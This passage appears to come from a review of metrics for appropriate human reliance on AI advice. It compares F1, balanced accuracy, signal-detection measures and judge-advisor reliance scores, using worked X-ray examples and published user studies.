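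Her worked example uses answers from an earlier study, in which six expert users judged predictions from a model that classified newspaper texts. She leaves out the predictions that the model itself was highly uncertain about. That leaves 24 answers, 12 about correct predictions and 12 about erroneous ones:

| | Correct prediction | Erroneous prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 11 | 7 |
| Mistrusted | 1 | 5 |

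The users trusted 18 predictions, of which 11 were correct, so user precision is 11/18, or 0.61. They trusted 11 of the 12 correct predictions, so user recall is 11/12, or 0.92. The F1 score is 0.73, which Löfström calls acceptable. The low precision fits the earlier study's analysis of the users' comments, which found that the explanations had persuaded some of them to accept predictions they should have rejected.

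If the six users had trusted all 24 predictions, precision would have been 12/24, or 0.50, recall would have been 1, and the F1 score would have been 0.67. Their actual F1 score was only about 0.07 higher. The gain is larger when measured by the number of correct judgments, since they judged 16 of the 24 predictions correctly and would have judged 12 correctly if they had trusted every prediction.

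### Why F1 can favour total trust

With the X-ray model, the F1 score for appropriate trust wrongly ranks a doctor who accepts every prediction above one who catches most of the errors. The selective doctor from the earlier example accepts 66 of the 80 correct predictions and 4 of the 20 erroneous ones. This doctor judges 82 predictions rightly and catches 16 errors, with a precision of 66/70, or 0.94, a recall of 66/80, or 0.825, and an F1 score of 0.88. The doctor who accepts everything judges 80 rightly and catches no errors, but has a precision of 0.80, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.89.

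The formula shows why. Written in terms of the four outcomes, it becomes

F1 = 2*Tt* / (2*Tt* + *Ft* + *Fm*).

F1 does not include true mistrust, so a doctor who catches an error raises F1 only by removing a false trust. A doctor who wrongly rejects a correct prediction loses a true trust and adds a false mistrust, which has a larger effect on F1. If the model's accuracy is *p*, a user scores a higher F1 than total trust only by catching more than 1/*p* errors for each correct prediction wrongly rejected. For the X-ray model, 1/*p* is 1.25. The selective doctor rejected 14 correct predictions and so needed to catch more than 17.5 errors, but caught 16. The doctor still made more right judgements than total trust would have, since that only required catching more than 14 errors.

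Leaving out one cell makes sense in the tasks for which engineers like F1, such as searching a large archive for a few relevant documents, where it doesn't matter how many thousands of irrelevant ones the search engine left out. But in decision support, correctly rejecting erroneous predictions is half of what explanations are for. If a researcher scored the same doctors on mistrust, counting correct rejections as the true positives, the selective doctor would have an F1 score of 0.64 and the doctor who accepts everything would score zero.

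F1 also makes it hard to compare studies, although Löfström recommends it for this purpose. Under total trust, precision equals the model's accuracy and recall is 1, so

F1 under total trust = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

This gives 0.67 for a model that is right half the time, 0.89 for one that is right 80% of the time and 0.97 for one that is right 95% of the time. The selective doctor scores 0.88, just below the relevant baseline, while the six expert users score only 0.73 but are above theirs. Precision has the same weakness as a measure of misuse. A user who misses every error of a 95% accurate model has a precision of 0.95, slightly higher than the selective doctor, who caught 16 of 20 errors.

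Löfström recommends measuring users before they see an explanation to get a baseline. This removes the difference in baselines within a single study, but F1 can still rise when an explanation merely persuades people to accept more predictions.

### Balanced accuracy

A simple remedy is to score users separately on correct and erroneous predictions and then take the average. This is balanced accuracy:

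balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct predictions accepted + share of erroneous predictions rejected)

The selective doctor accepted 82.5% of the correct predictions and rejected 80% of the erroneous ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.81. The doctor who accepts everything accepts all the correct predictions but rejects none of the erroneous ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.50. Accepting predictions at random also gives 0.50 on average, whatever the acceptance rate or the model's accuracy. For the six experts in Löfström's example, balanced accuracy is 0.67.

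Balanced accuracy gives the X-ray model's 20 errors in 100 predictions the same total weight as its 80 correct predictions, so each error counts four times as much as a correct prediction. This weighting may suit a hospital where accepting an erroneous prediction does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. But if both mistakes are equally bad, a doctor can improve balanced accuracy while making worse decisions overall.

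### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory measures how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart separately from how readily the person says yes. All the scores so far combine the two. Psychologists use the theory to study judgements from imperfect evidence, such as whether a faint tone sounded. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how well people detect inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

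Imagine that each prediction gives the doctor a weak or strong impression that it is correct. Correct predictions tend to give stronger impressions than erroneous ones, but the impressions overlap in strength. The doctor accepts a prediction if the impression is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of correct and erroneous predictions, measured in standard deviations. Bias, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages. The doctor accepts readily when *c* is negative and tends to reject when it is positive.

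Researchers can't observe impressions, but they can work backwards from behaviour. The hit rate *H* is the share of correct predictions that the user accepts, and the false alarm rate *F* is the share of erroneous predictions that the user accepts. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. For the selective doctor, *H* is 0.825 and *F* is 0.20. The *z* values are 0.935 and −0.842, which give a *d′* of 1.78 and a *c* of −0.05. This doctor discriminates well and has almost no bias either way.

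For total trust, both rates are 1 and *z*(1) is infinite. In principle, *d′* is zero, since the user accepts correct and erroneous predictions equally often, and the bias is extreme. Researchers often avoid the infinity by adding 0.5 to every cell of the table. With 80 correct and 20 erroneous predictions, this correction gives total trust a *d′* of 0.52 and a *c* of −2.24. A user who accepted every prediction without looking at an X-ray could therefore appear able to tell correct predictions from erroneous ones. This apparent sensitivity comes entirely from adding the same amount to groups of different sizes, and it disappears if the additions are proportional to the group sizes.

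The separation is useful because a user can have good sensitivity but the wrong threshold. The X-ray model is right four times as often as it is wrong, so the selective doctor should accept predictions on weaker evidence, unless accepting an erroneous prediction is worse than rejecting a correct one. With almost the same *d′* but a lower threshold, the doctor would accept about 76 of the correct predictions and 9 of the erroneous ones, and would judge 87 predictions correctly instead of 82. Balanced accuracy, however, would fall from 0.81 to 0.75.

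| User | Correct accepted (of 80) | Erroneous accepted (of 20) | Right judgements | F1 | Balanced accuracy | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 66 | 4 | 82 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 1.78 | −0.05 |
| Selective, lower threshold | 76 | 9 | 87 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 1.77 | −0.76 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0 | Extreme |
| Accepts 80% at random | 64 | 16 | 68 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.84 |

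Of these measures, *d′* comes closest to measuring whether an explanation helped people tell correct predictions from erroneous ones. It does not measure whether they used that ability well. To measure that, a researcher has to count right decisions, weighted if necessary by the harm of each kind of mistake.

Sensitivity is also hard to estimate from few erroneous predictions. If the selective doctor had accepted one more, *d′* would have dropped from 1.78 to 1.61. In the leaf experiment, each participant saw seven incorrect recommendations per condition, so a single answer moved the false alarm rate by 14 percentage points. Some versions of the measures don't assume bell curves. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025), a paper on recommender systems that explain their suggestions, uses one called *A′*, which runs from 0.5 for no discrimination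 to 1 for perfect discrimination. The selective doctor's *A′* is 0.88.

### Signal detection in studies of AI advice

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these formulas to ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on matters that included skin cancer, deepfakes and fake hotel reviews. They counted only the cases in which a person's own judgement differed from the AI's. In those cases people adopted the advice 34% of the time when it was correct and 20% of the time when it was incorrect, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. People had a weak ability to tell good advice from bad and a strong tendency to stick to their own view. (Because cases of agreement are left out, these values aren't comparable with those for the X-ray doctors.)

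Sensitivity and bias can require different remedies. In the hotel-review data, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, barely above chance, so simply taking more advice would have improved their decisions considerably. In a set of book reviews, people and the AI were about equally accurate and bias was already close to neutral. Accepting advice more readily would have helped little there, and people could have improved much only by getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. When the AI also gave explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either sensitivity or bias.

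Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran a binary test on explanations from large language models. Five groups of 25 high school graduates judged answers to entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, chosen to be too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw four correct and four incorrect answers and earned 25 cents for every right judgement. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups each saw one addition, which was the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of that trace, an argument that the answer was correct, or arguments both for and against it. In the table below, *d′* and *c* are calculated from the acceptance rates using the formulas above.

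| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Right judgements | F1 | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.57 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.64 | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.63 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.60 | 0.39 | −0.22 |
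| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.66 | 0.57 | −0.39 |

Half the answers were correct, so a user who accepted all of them would have had an F1 score of 0.67, higher than any group achieved. But that user would have judged only 50% of the answers correctly, and all five groups exceeded that percentage.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, because no other group accepted both more correct answers and fewer incorrect ones than the group that saw nothing. But their figures show that the groups that saw a reasoning trace or a summary did both as well, though the trace lowered acceptance of incorrect answers by only 0.2 percentage points. Measured by *d′*, the group that saw reasoning traces had about the same sensitivity as the group that saw both arguments, and differed from it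 mainly in accepting more answers, both correct and incorrect. If accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake, the two-sided arguments are still the better choice, but because people who saw them accepted answers less readily, not because they were better at telling which were correct. With only about 100 judgements of correct answers and 100 of incorrect ones per group, chance could account for much of the difference between any two groups.

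The same data show why a reasonable overall acceptance rate is weak evidence that users can tell correct answers from wrong ones. Palod and colleagues describe the group that saw two-sided arguments as better calibrated because it judged 57.3% of the answers to be correct when 50% were. The group that saw no explanation also judged 57.3% to be correct, yet it had the worst discrimination of any group.

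An explanation can raise people's overall score simply by making them accept advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of incorrect advice they overrode did not change significantly. The paper warns against taking the higher overall score as evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

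Other researchers use *d′* and *c* to measure something else, so comparing the numbers is risky. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. A hit in their study is finding a theme that is there, whatever the AI has recommended. With X-rays, a hit would be finding a fracture rather than accepting a correct prediction. People who received recommendations were no more accurate or sensitive than people without AI, but they needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The threshold *c* was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation. People still remained cautious on average, because the threshold without AI was 1.16. A similar shift among doctors would mean fewer missed fractures and more needless casts, and a researcher who looked only at accuracy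 would not notice it.

*Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) also uses *d′* to measure task performance, in this case sorting images with and without mock AI advice. The 131 participants did better with correct advice than they had alone, and worse with incorrect advice. An instruction to stay sceptical made no clear difference. Its Bayesian analysis gives a range of plausible values for *d′* instead of a single figure. The range widens when there are few trials, which is useful when a fairly good AI provides few errors to learn from.

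### Numerical predictions

The binary test assumes that a prediction is either correct or not, but many models predict numbers, such as a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. A prediction of 11.0 years is neither simply right nor wrong if the true figure is 11.3. Löfström suggests asking users for an interval that they believe contains the true value. Whether the interval contains the true value is a yes-or-no outcome, so she proposes to calculate user precision, recall and F1 as before. Users can adjust the width of the interval to reflect how confident they are. The idea comes from conformal regression, which turns a model's single number into an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

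The proposal needs more work before researchers could use it. Checking whether the true value falls inside the user's interval gives two outcomes, but precision and recall need four. To get four, a researcher would have to decide when the model's prediction counts as correct, perhaps when it is within six months of the truth, and when the user counts as trusting it, perhaps when it falls inside the user's interval. The proposal also has no penalty for wide intervals, although Löfström treats width as a sign of uncertainty. A doctor who always answered "between 0 and 20 years" would therefore get the best score, because that interval always contains the true bone age.

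### What a yes-or-no answer loses

If one doctor is 51% sure that a prediction is correct and another is 99% sure, both accept it, and the test records the same answer for both. The difference matters in practice because the less certain doctor might ask for a second scan if the form allowed it. Confidence ratings capture some of this difference. Researchers can use them to check, for example, whether the predictions that doctors accept with 90% confidence are correct about 90% of the time. Löfström raises the possibility of adding users' certainty to her measures for classification but leaves the method to future work. Yang and colleagues collected ratings of comfort but analysed them separately from the decisions to follow or not.

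A user who correctly rejects a prediction also does not necessarily know the right answer, unless there are only two options. In the leaf experiment, a participant who correctly rejected "hazel" had nine other names left and did not have to choose one. A participant who judged every prediction correctly would have scored 100% but identified only the same 20 leaves as someone who followed every recommendation. That is still an improvement, because knowing that a leaf is unidentified is better than labelling it wrongly, but the improvement is smaller than the gap between 74% and 100% suggests.

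The answer also doesn't show whether the prediction had any influence. A specialist who reads every X-ray without looking at the model's predictions and is right 90% of the time will agree with about 72 of its correct predictions and disagree with about 18 of its erroneous ones, if the two kinds are equally hard to read. This gives a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and a *d′* of 2.56, better than any doctor in the table above, although the specialist places no trust in the model, appropriate or inappropriate. It is also disputed whether following a prediction is a form of trust at all.

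Palod and colleagues chose problems beyond their participants' reach for this reason. Some participants still said they knew the answer to a particular problem at once. Participants who saw no explanation judged correctly 80% of the time on such problems and 46.7% of the time on problems they said they could not solve. A binary test therefore measures skill at the task along with any help from the explanation, and separating the two requires a record of what the user would have decided without the model.

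## The view that reliance should be judged against the user's own first decision

Suppose a doctor sees an obvious break in an X-ray and then notices that the model also predicted a fracture. The doctor has agreed with a correct prediction but has not relied on it.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, make this their main objection to the binary test. It also applies to mistakes. When a doctor accepts a wrong answer of "no fracture", the doctor may have abandoned a correct first decision because of the advice, or may have already missed the break. The patient goes home with a broken wrist either way, but Schemmer and colleagues see a major ethical difference between the two mistakes. The difference also matters in practice, because changing how the advice is presented could prevent the first mistake but might do nothing about the second.

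### Deciding twice

The remedy is to ask the user for two decisions. The user first examines the case alone and commits to an answer. The user then sees the advice, with or without an explanation, and either keeps the first answer or changes it. Researchers can compare both answers and the advice with the ground truth.

The procedure comes from psychological research on how people take advice from one another. Psychologists call it a judge-advisor system, in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor offers an opinion. Raees and Papangelis cite a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley for it. According to Schemmer and colleagues, researchers in this field have mainly studied how readily people accept advice. For numerical estimates, one measure is the weight of advice, which is the distance the judge moves towards the advice divided by the distance between the first estimate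 and the advice. A doctor who first puts a child's bone age at 10 years, sees a prediction of 12 and settles on 11 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight is the same whether the true bone age is 9 or 12, so it can't show whether the doctor was right to move.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues add the ground truth and define two measures, which they call the appropriateness of reliance when taken together:

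relative AI reliance = (first decision wrong, advice right, user switches to the advice) / (all cases with first decision wrong and advice right)

relative self-reliance = (first decision right, advice wrong, user keeps the first decision) / (all cases with first decision right and advice wrong)

Both measures run from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues expect that nobody will score 1 on both in practice, because some of a model's errors are random and show no signs that a user could notice.

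If a doctor working alone is right on 70 of the 100 X-rays, and the doctor's errors are unrelated to the model's, both are right in 56 cases and both are wrong in 6. Only the model is right in 24 cases, and only the doctor in 14. After seeing the advice, the doctor switches to the model's answer in 18 of the 24, for a relative AI reliance of 0.75, and keeps the original answer in 7 of the 14, for a relative self-reliance of 0.50. If the doctor leaves the other 62 answers unchanged, 56 + 18 + 7 = 81 decisions are right. Only 38 of the 100 cases count towards either measure.

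The binary test would miss most of this. The advice changed 25 of the doctor's decisions, but the final answers give a *d′* of 1.05, the same as if the doctor had ignored the model completely.

The two measures need reading as a pair, because either is easy to maximise alone:

| What the doctor does when the model disagrees | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
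| Always switches | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Never switches | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75 |
| Switches as in the example | 0.75 | 0.50 | 81 |
| Always chooses rightly | 1 | 1 | 94 |

The two scores add up to about 1 for anyone who is equally likely to switch whether the advice is right or wrong. The doctor in the example totals 1.25, having switched to correct advice 75% of the time and rejected wrong advice 50% of the time. A high score on one measure with a low score on the other may only reflect a general willingness, or unwillingness, to switch.

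Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when the user with advice does better than both the user alone and the model alone. They also give an inequality for when this happens, assuming that the user changes nothing in the cases where the two agree:

relative self-reliance × *IA* > (1 − relative AI reliance) × *CA*

*IA* is the number of cases in which only the user is right at first, and *CA* is the number in which only the model is right. The left side counts the model's errors that the user avoids, and the right side counts the correct advice that the user rejects. In the example, the inequality is 7 > 6, so the doctor gets one more case right than the model.

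However, the inequality only guarantees a better result than the model's. A specialist might be right in 90 of 100 cases alone, again with errors unrelated to the model's. Only the model is then right in 8 cases, and only the specialist in 18. If the specialist switches to the model's answer in half of each group, the inequality holds (9 > 4), and the specialist makes 85 right decisions. That is better than the model's 80 but worse than the 90 the specialist would have made without advice. To improve on their own first decisions, users must also gain more from good switches than they lose from bad ones, and here the specialist gains 4 and loses 9.

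### An experiment with hotel reviews

To try out the measures, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and analysed data from 199 of them. The advice came from a classifier with an accuracy of 86%, but the experimenters chose each person's 16 reviews so that the advice was right for eight and wrong for eight. They did not tell participants how accurate the classifier was. Participants judged each review without advice, then saw the advice and judged the review again, earning 12 cents for every correct decision. About half saw only the advice. The others also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the classifier, which were identified with LIME, a common post-hoc method.

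| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| First decisions correct | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Final decisions correct | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (*p* = 0.05), and the small fall in relative self-reliance was not significant. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance without making people more gullible.

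They also take the 71.9% in the group without explanations as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. This is unlikely, because these participants switched to correct advice about 30% of the time and to wrong advice about 28% of the time. These participants mostly kept their first answers and hardly distinguished between correct and wrong advice. With highlighted words, the figures were 39% and 31%, a larger but still modest difference.

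Schemmer and colleagues argue that the explanations made people more selective, not just more willing to switch to the AI's advice, because mere willingness would have lowered relative self-reliance significantly. This argument is weak, because the score did fall and a non-significant fall may still be real. The accuracy figures are better evidence for their view. The advice was right only half the time, less often than people's own first decisions, so switching more often at random should have lowered accuracy. Between the first and final decisions, accuracy rose by 2.45 percentage points in the group with explanations and fell by 1.56 points in the other group, a significant difference. Part of this difference may be due to chance, since the group with explanations started lower and the two groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly. Final accuracy also did not differ significantly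 from unaided accuracy, so Schemmer and colleagues found no appropriate reliance by their own definition.

Trust ratings were almost identical in the two groups, at about 4.4 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected what the explanations changed. People who gave higher ratings had higher relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, meaning they followed more advice, both correct and incorrect.

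### Three ways to label the same decisions

Raees and Papangelis sort their 22 studies into three views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies used the traditional view, which is the binary test and leaves out the user's first decision. Another ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view, which is the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two used a dominance view, which treats the advice as an influence on the user that can do good or harm. Twenty of the 22 studies collected a first decision, so at least eight of the ten that used the traditional view had one available.

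Two decisions and one piece of advice, each either right or wrong, give eight possible sequences. The last column below shows how often each occurs for the doctor in the example.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance | 6 |
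| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 7 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 7 |
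| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance | 56 |

On the traditional view, the doctor over-relied 13 times, but in six of those cases the doctor had given the same wrong answer before seeing the advice. In 56 of the 81 cases of appropriate reliance, the doctor was right from the start and the model agreed. The appropriateness view leaves out both the six cases and the 56.

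The dominance view comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which defines technological dominance as the influence that an AI system can exert on human judgement. This influence is harmful in automation bias, when people give up right answers for wrong advice, and beneficial in algorithm appreciation, when correct advice leads them to fix wrong ones. Some of the labels can be confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance" means that a user who was wrong takes correct advice, which Schemmer and colleagues regard as the right thing to do.

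Cabitza and colleagues measure dominance with odds ratios. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out the formulas. For automation bias, the formula is

[*DOR* / (*N* − *DOR*)] × [(*N* − *BSR*) / *BSR*],

where *DOR* is the number of right answers that the user gave up for wrong advice, *BSR* is the number that the user kept against wrong advice, and *N* is the total number of cases. A value above 1 means that the user gave up right answers more often than they kept them. For the doctor in the example both numbers are 7, so the result is exactly 1. A matching ratio, called detrimental algorithmic aversion, compares the correct advice that the user turned down with the correct advice that the user took. The doctor turned down 6 pieces and took 18, for a ratio of 0.29, where a value below 1 is good.

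Casolin and colleagues argue that these ratios measure the same effects as Schemmer's two scores and would produce identical plots on suitable scales. A ratio of 1 does always correspond to a score of 0.50, but other values match only approximately because the ratios also depend on *N*. If the doctor had met 16 cases in which only the model was right and switched in 12 of them, relative AI reliance would still be 0.75, but the aversion ratio would be 0.31. This difference hardly matters, and Casolin and colleagues used Schemmer's scores because they are easier to interpret.

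Cabitza and colleagues applied their measures to four medical case studies. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, negative dominance was higher when the AI gave explanations, while the evidence on positive dominance was mixed. The hotel-review experiment had found a benefit and no significant harm. The two sets of measures are nearly interchangeable, so the choice between them can't explain the different results.

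### Wrong explanations of right predictions

A doctor can also reject correct advice for a good reason. Suppose the doctor's first answer is "no fracture" and the model correctly answers "fracture", but the explanation's coloured patch covers the printed label in the corner of the film. The doctor concludes that the model has made a mistake and keeps the first answer. Schemmer and colleagues would record this as incorrect self-reliance, although the doctor used the explanation as its designers intended.

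Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, extend the scheme to deal with such cases. They record whether the explanation was correct as well as whether the prediction was, which splits each of Schemmer's four outcomes in two and can change the diagnosis. Suppose the explanation was correct in 16 of the 24 cases in which only the model was right, and incorrect in the other 8. If the doctor switched in 15 of the 16 and 3 of the 8, relative AI reliance is still 0.75 overall, but 0.94 with correct explanations and 0.38 with incorrect ones. The method that produces the explanations would then need repair, while the doctor would need little training. Morrison and colleagues also propose a measure called deception of reliance, which compares how far incorrect and correct explanations mislead people.

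In their experiment, 136 people with different levels of expertise identified birds, first alone and then with an AI's advice and an explanation. Some saw explanations in words and others saw example pictures. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), incorrect explanations reduced accuracy, particularly among non-experts. Casolin and colleagues add that example pictures which disagreed with the AI's suggestion were especially deceptive. They suspect that participants used the pictures as a quick sign of whether to trust the AI, instead of to check its answer. They also point out that the AI was much more accurate than many participants, for whom following it was a good strategy whatever the explanation showed.

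Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that marking an explanation as either correct or incorrect is a simplification. A patch that covers half the break and half the label is neither. The mark also depends on whether researchers compare the explanation with the wrist or with how the model reached its answer. If the X-ray model based its answer on the printed label, then a patch over the label is accurate even though it misses the break, and the doctor has learned how the model happened to reach the right answer.

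### How deciding first changes the user

Schemmer and colleagues admit that the two-step procedure alters the behaviour it is meant to measure. They note that someone who has already worked through a case is better prepared to question the advice, and cite earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues suggesting that this may reduce over-reliance. People may also become attached to an answer once they have given it, an effect called anchoring. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that anchoring contributed to the low relative AI reliance in their own experiment. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, developed further measures of an AI's influence on medical decisions. In decisions about MRI scans, they found substantial "self-anchoring bias", which undermined the AI's potential benefit.

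If anchoring lowers relative AI reliance by the same amount with and without explanations, say ten points, the measured difference between the two groups is still correct. But the effect may differ between the groups, in which case asking for a first decision could understate both the benefits and the harms of explanations. An explanation that works by making people stop and think will seem to achieve little if everyone has just done so. One that works by giving people a quick reason to agree may look less harmful than it would be in the workplace, because deciding first protects them from agreeing too quickly.

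A hospital can give a better reply if it adopts the procedure for everyday use. If its doctors record their own reading before they see the model's answer, the measures describe their real working conditions, including anchoring. This would take extra time, and the hospital would have to check that doctors take the first reading seriously when they know they can change it.

With repeated use, the user's first decision may also stop being independent of the AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to tell common cold, influenza and dengue fever apart with the help of an AI tool. One version of the tool was trained on data with too many dengue cases. The researchers noted that working with the AI repeatedly could influence the answers people gave before seeing its next advice, and they included trial order in their analysis. If a doctor's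 own readings of X-rays gradually move closer to the model's output, the first answers will agree with it more often and the measures will show less reliance, even though the model's influence has grown. Researchers can check for this drift by collecting some decisions before people have seen any advice.

### Work without a first decision

In many workplaces, users see the AI's advice from the start, and nobody records what they would have decided alone. Four of the studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this arrangement, at least for part of the work. Without the user's own first decision, researchers can't calculate either of Schemmer's measures directly.

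Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the user's first decision when it is missing. Researchers could collect people's unaided answers to a set of cases and use them to build a statistical model that predicts what a user would have said about each new case. They describe this as an approximation too. It would probably work better for groups than for individuals, since two doctors with the same overall accuracy can miss different fractures.

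A simpler approach is to compare doctors who have the advice with similar doctors who don't. If the first group makes 81 right decisions and the second makes 70, the advice has improved the total by 11. This comparison requires no second decision and doesn't change the normal workflow, but it only gives the net effect. In the running example, the doctor corrected 18 mistakes and made 7 new ones. An explanation that helped the doctor correct 11 mistakes and make no new ones would have produced the same total, and the hospital would have much less reason to worry.

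### The cases that the measures leave out

Discarding the cases in which the user's first decision matches the AI's advice loses the most information. Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for discarding them. If the final decision also matches, there is no way to tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgement. If the user instead changes their answer, they have followed neither the advice nor their first decision, so it is doubtful whether "reliance" is the right word.

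Both reasons support this definition of reliance, but explanations can still matter when the user and the model initially agree. In the example, the doctor and the model give the same wrong answer for 6 patients. Suppose the coloured patch is in such an odd place that the doctor looks again and corrects 3 of the 6. The number of right decisions rises from 81 to 84, but neither of Schemmer's scores changes. Agreement can also do harm, by making a doctor who was unsure of a wrong answer certain enough to send the patient home. The dominance view has names for all eight sequences, but its two ratios count the same four outcomes as Schemmer's measures, so they don't capture these effects either. Researchers can measure most of these effects by also reporting final accuracy and by asking for confidence before and after the advice, as Schemmer and colleagues did.

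When there are more than two options, Schemmer's measures also leave out some clear cases of reliance. Suppose a leaf is from a birch, the user first answers "oak", and the classifier outputs "hazel". If the user switches to "hazel", the advice has changed the decision. But the first decision and the advice were both wrong, so the case falls in the first row of the table and the measures don't count it.

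The remaining cases may be few. The doctor's relative self-reliance is calculated from 14 X-rays, and keeping the first decision in one more of them would raise it from 0.50 to 0.57. Researchers usually have far fewer cases per person, so Schemmer and colleagues pool everybody's cases. Casolin and colleagues object that pooling gives people with poor first decisions too much weight in relative AI reliance, since they supply more of the cases. If two participants each start out wrong once, and only the second switches, the pooled score is 0.50. If the second participant instead starts out wrong twice and switches both times, the pooled score rises to 0.67, although neither person's rate of switching has changed.

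Casolin and colleagues score each participant separately and average the results. When a participant's first decisions always match the advice, the formulas divide zero by zero. The researchers give such a participant 0.50 on both measures, reasoning that this score represents neither appropriate nor inappropriate reliance. But somebody who tosses a coin at every disagreement also scores 0.50. Leaving participants with no relevant cases out of the average, and reporting how many there were, would distinguish these participants from those who toss a coin.

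## The view that trust is a belief that needs good grounds

Two doctors use the X-ray model and make the same decisions. The first has read a trial of the model and reviews its errors every month. The second trusts it because the screen looks professional. Both correctly believe it is right 80% of the time, so they score the same on calibration and on any measure based on their decisions. Then a software update lowers the model's accuracy to 60%. The first doctor notices at the next review and goes back to reading X-rays without it, which gives 70 right decisions in 100, while the second keeps following the model and gets 60.

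Some researchers see trust as a belief that is appropriate only if the user has good grounds for it. They would say that only the first doctor's trust was appropriate, even before the update.

### Reliance without trust

People sometimes follow a system they don't believe in. German police officers have limited freedom to depart from the recommendations of crime-prediction software, according to Mehrotra, Gadiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*. An officer who thinks the software is useless may therefore patrol where it recommends, and would appear to trust it if judged by a log of patrols. In the same paper's experiment, 12 of 180 members of the public reported that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the AI's answer because checking it was too much work.

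Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2024), in *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents*, recorded beliefs and choices separately. Their 160 participants estimated the calories in 15 dishes from photographs. For each dish, participants picked one of four answers and then saw an AI assistant's answer with an explanation. They ticked a box if they thought the AI could estimate better than they could, then chose whose answer to use. Depending on the type of explanation, participants chose against their stated belief in 28% to 41% of rounds.

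These figures probably exaggerate the conflict. The researchers took an unticked box to mean that the participant believed they were better than the AI, but some participants may have seen no difference or not bothered to tick it. Participants also had to choose between themselves and the AI even when the choice made no difference because both had given the same answer.

The study counts trust as appropriate only if the participant both believed in and chose the party whose answer was at least as close to the truth. The last column below also includes rounds in which participants made a good choice against their stated belief.

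| Explanation | Appropriate trust | Good choice against stated belief | All good choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 41.8% | 32.7% | 74.5% |
| Stressed honesty about uncertainty | 43.3% | 28.5% | 71.8% |
| Stressed how the AI decided | 41.0% | 30.2% | 71.2% |
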